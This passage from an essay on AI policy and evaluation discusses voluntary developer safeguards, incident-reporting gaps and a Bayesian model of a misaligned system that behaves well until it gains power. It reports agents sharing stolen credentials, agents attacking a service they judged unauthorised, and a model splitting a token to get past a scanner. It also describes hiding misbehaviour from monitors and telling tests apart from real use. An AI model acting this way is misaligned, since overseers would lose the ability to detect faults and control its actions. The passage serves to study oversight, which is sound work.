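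Anthropic changed its training after the false police tip, and later, separately, paused new releases to improve its filters against misuse. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on choices like these, including whether developers are willing, or obliged, to hold a model back when something looks wrong. Amodei proposes legislation built on five principles, which *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists. One would place outside evaluators inside AI companies with the same kind of access as employees, so they could see internal use that the public can't.

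Almost all of these changes were voluntary, and a company can reverse them when a competitor pulls ahead. The legal duty to report incidents is patchy. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds important limits in the European rules and doubts that US state laws are well suited to events like the one at Hugging Face. It gives two more examples from 2026 that became public only later, one involving the software distribution service RubyGems and the other an Australian government health portal.

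Gaps like these matter because lawmakers can learn only from what they hear about. Releasing a chatbot shows them that AI can write a speech, but not that the developer's internal AI agents have been sharing stolen credentials. Impressive releases also attract investors, as ChatGPT did, so the same release can lead to both new rules and a faster race between developers.

### Systems that behave well until it matters

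All the benefits described so far depend on people noticing a system's faults. A misaligned system that behaved well until it had enough power would do each task at the bank perfectly, so every promotion would look justified. Narayanan and Kapoor's requirement would remove systems with visible faults but let this one through. Similarly, retraining a system to stop visible tampering can leave hidden tampering in place.

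How much a clean record proves depends on how well such a system hides. Call it a patient system, and suppose that on any one task it gives itself away with probability $s$, and that people notice with probability $d$. An aligned system never does anything suspicious. After $N$ tasks without an alarm,

$$\frac{P(\text{patient}\mid\text{clean})}{P(\text{aligned}\mid\text{clean})}=\frac{P(\text{patient})}{P(\text{aligned})}\times(1-sd)^N.$$

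If the system slips once in 1,000 tasks and people notice one slip in 20, then 5,000 tasks with no noticed slip reduce the odds that it is patient by only 22%, while 100,000 such tasks reduce them about 150-fold. This is an argument for wide use, because customers supply far more tasks than any test. But if the system never slips in minor roles, $s$ is zero and such tasks don't change the odds, however many there are.

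Today's models are not that careful. OpenAI's agents discussed their attack on a message board and wrote in their reasoning that it was probably unauthorised. The long-running model wrote, in comments its user could read, that it was splitting the token to get past the scanner. Developers should be able to learn a lot from systems this open. This openness may not last, because models can often tell ordinary tests from real use, and training against visible misbehaviour can teach them to hide it. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that the most advanced models are becoming harder to monitor. If models became less open, $s$ and $d$ in the equation would both fall, and developers would need many more clean tasks to learn the same amount.

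Wider use can provide some of the missing evidence, but only about the jobs people have already given the system. If it would behave differently once it controlled a power grid or the training of its successor, people would find out only after giving it that control. A developer can first test the system in a simulation of the job, which is useful as long as the system can't tell that it's in a simulation.
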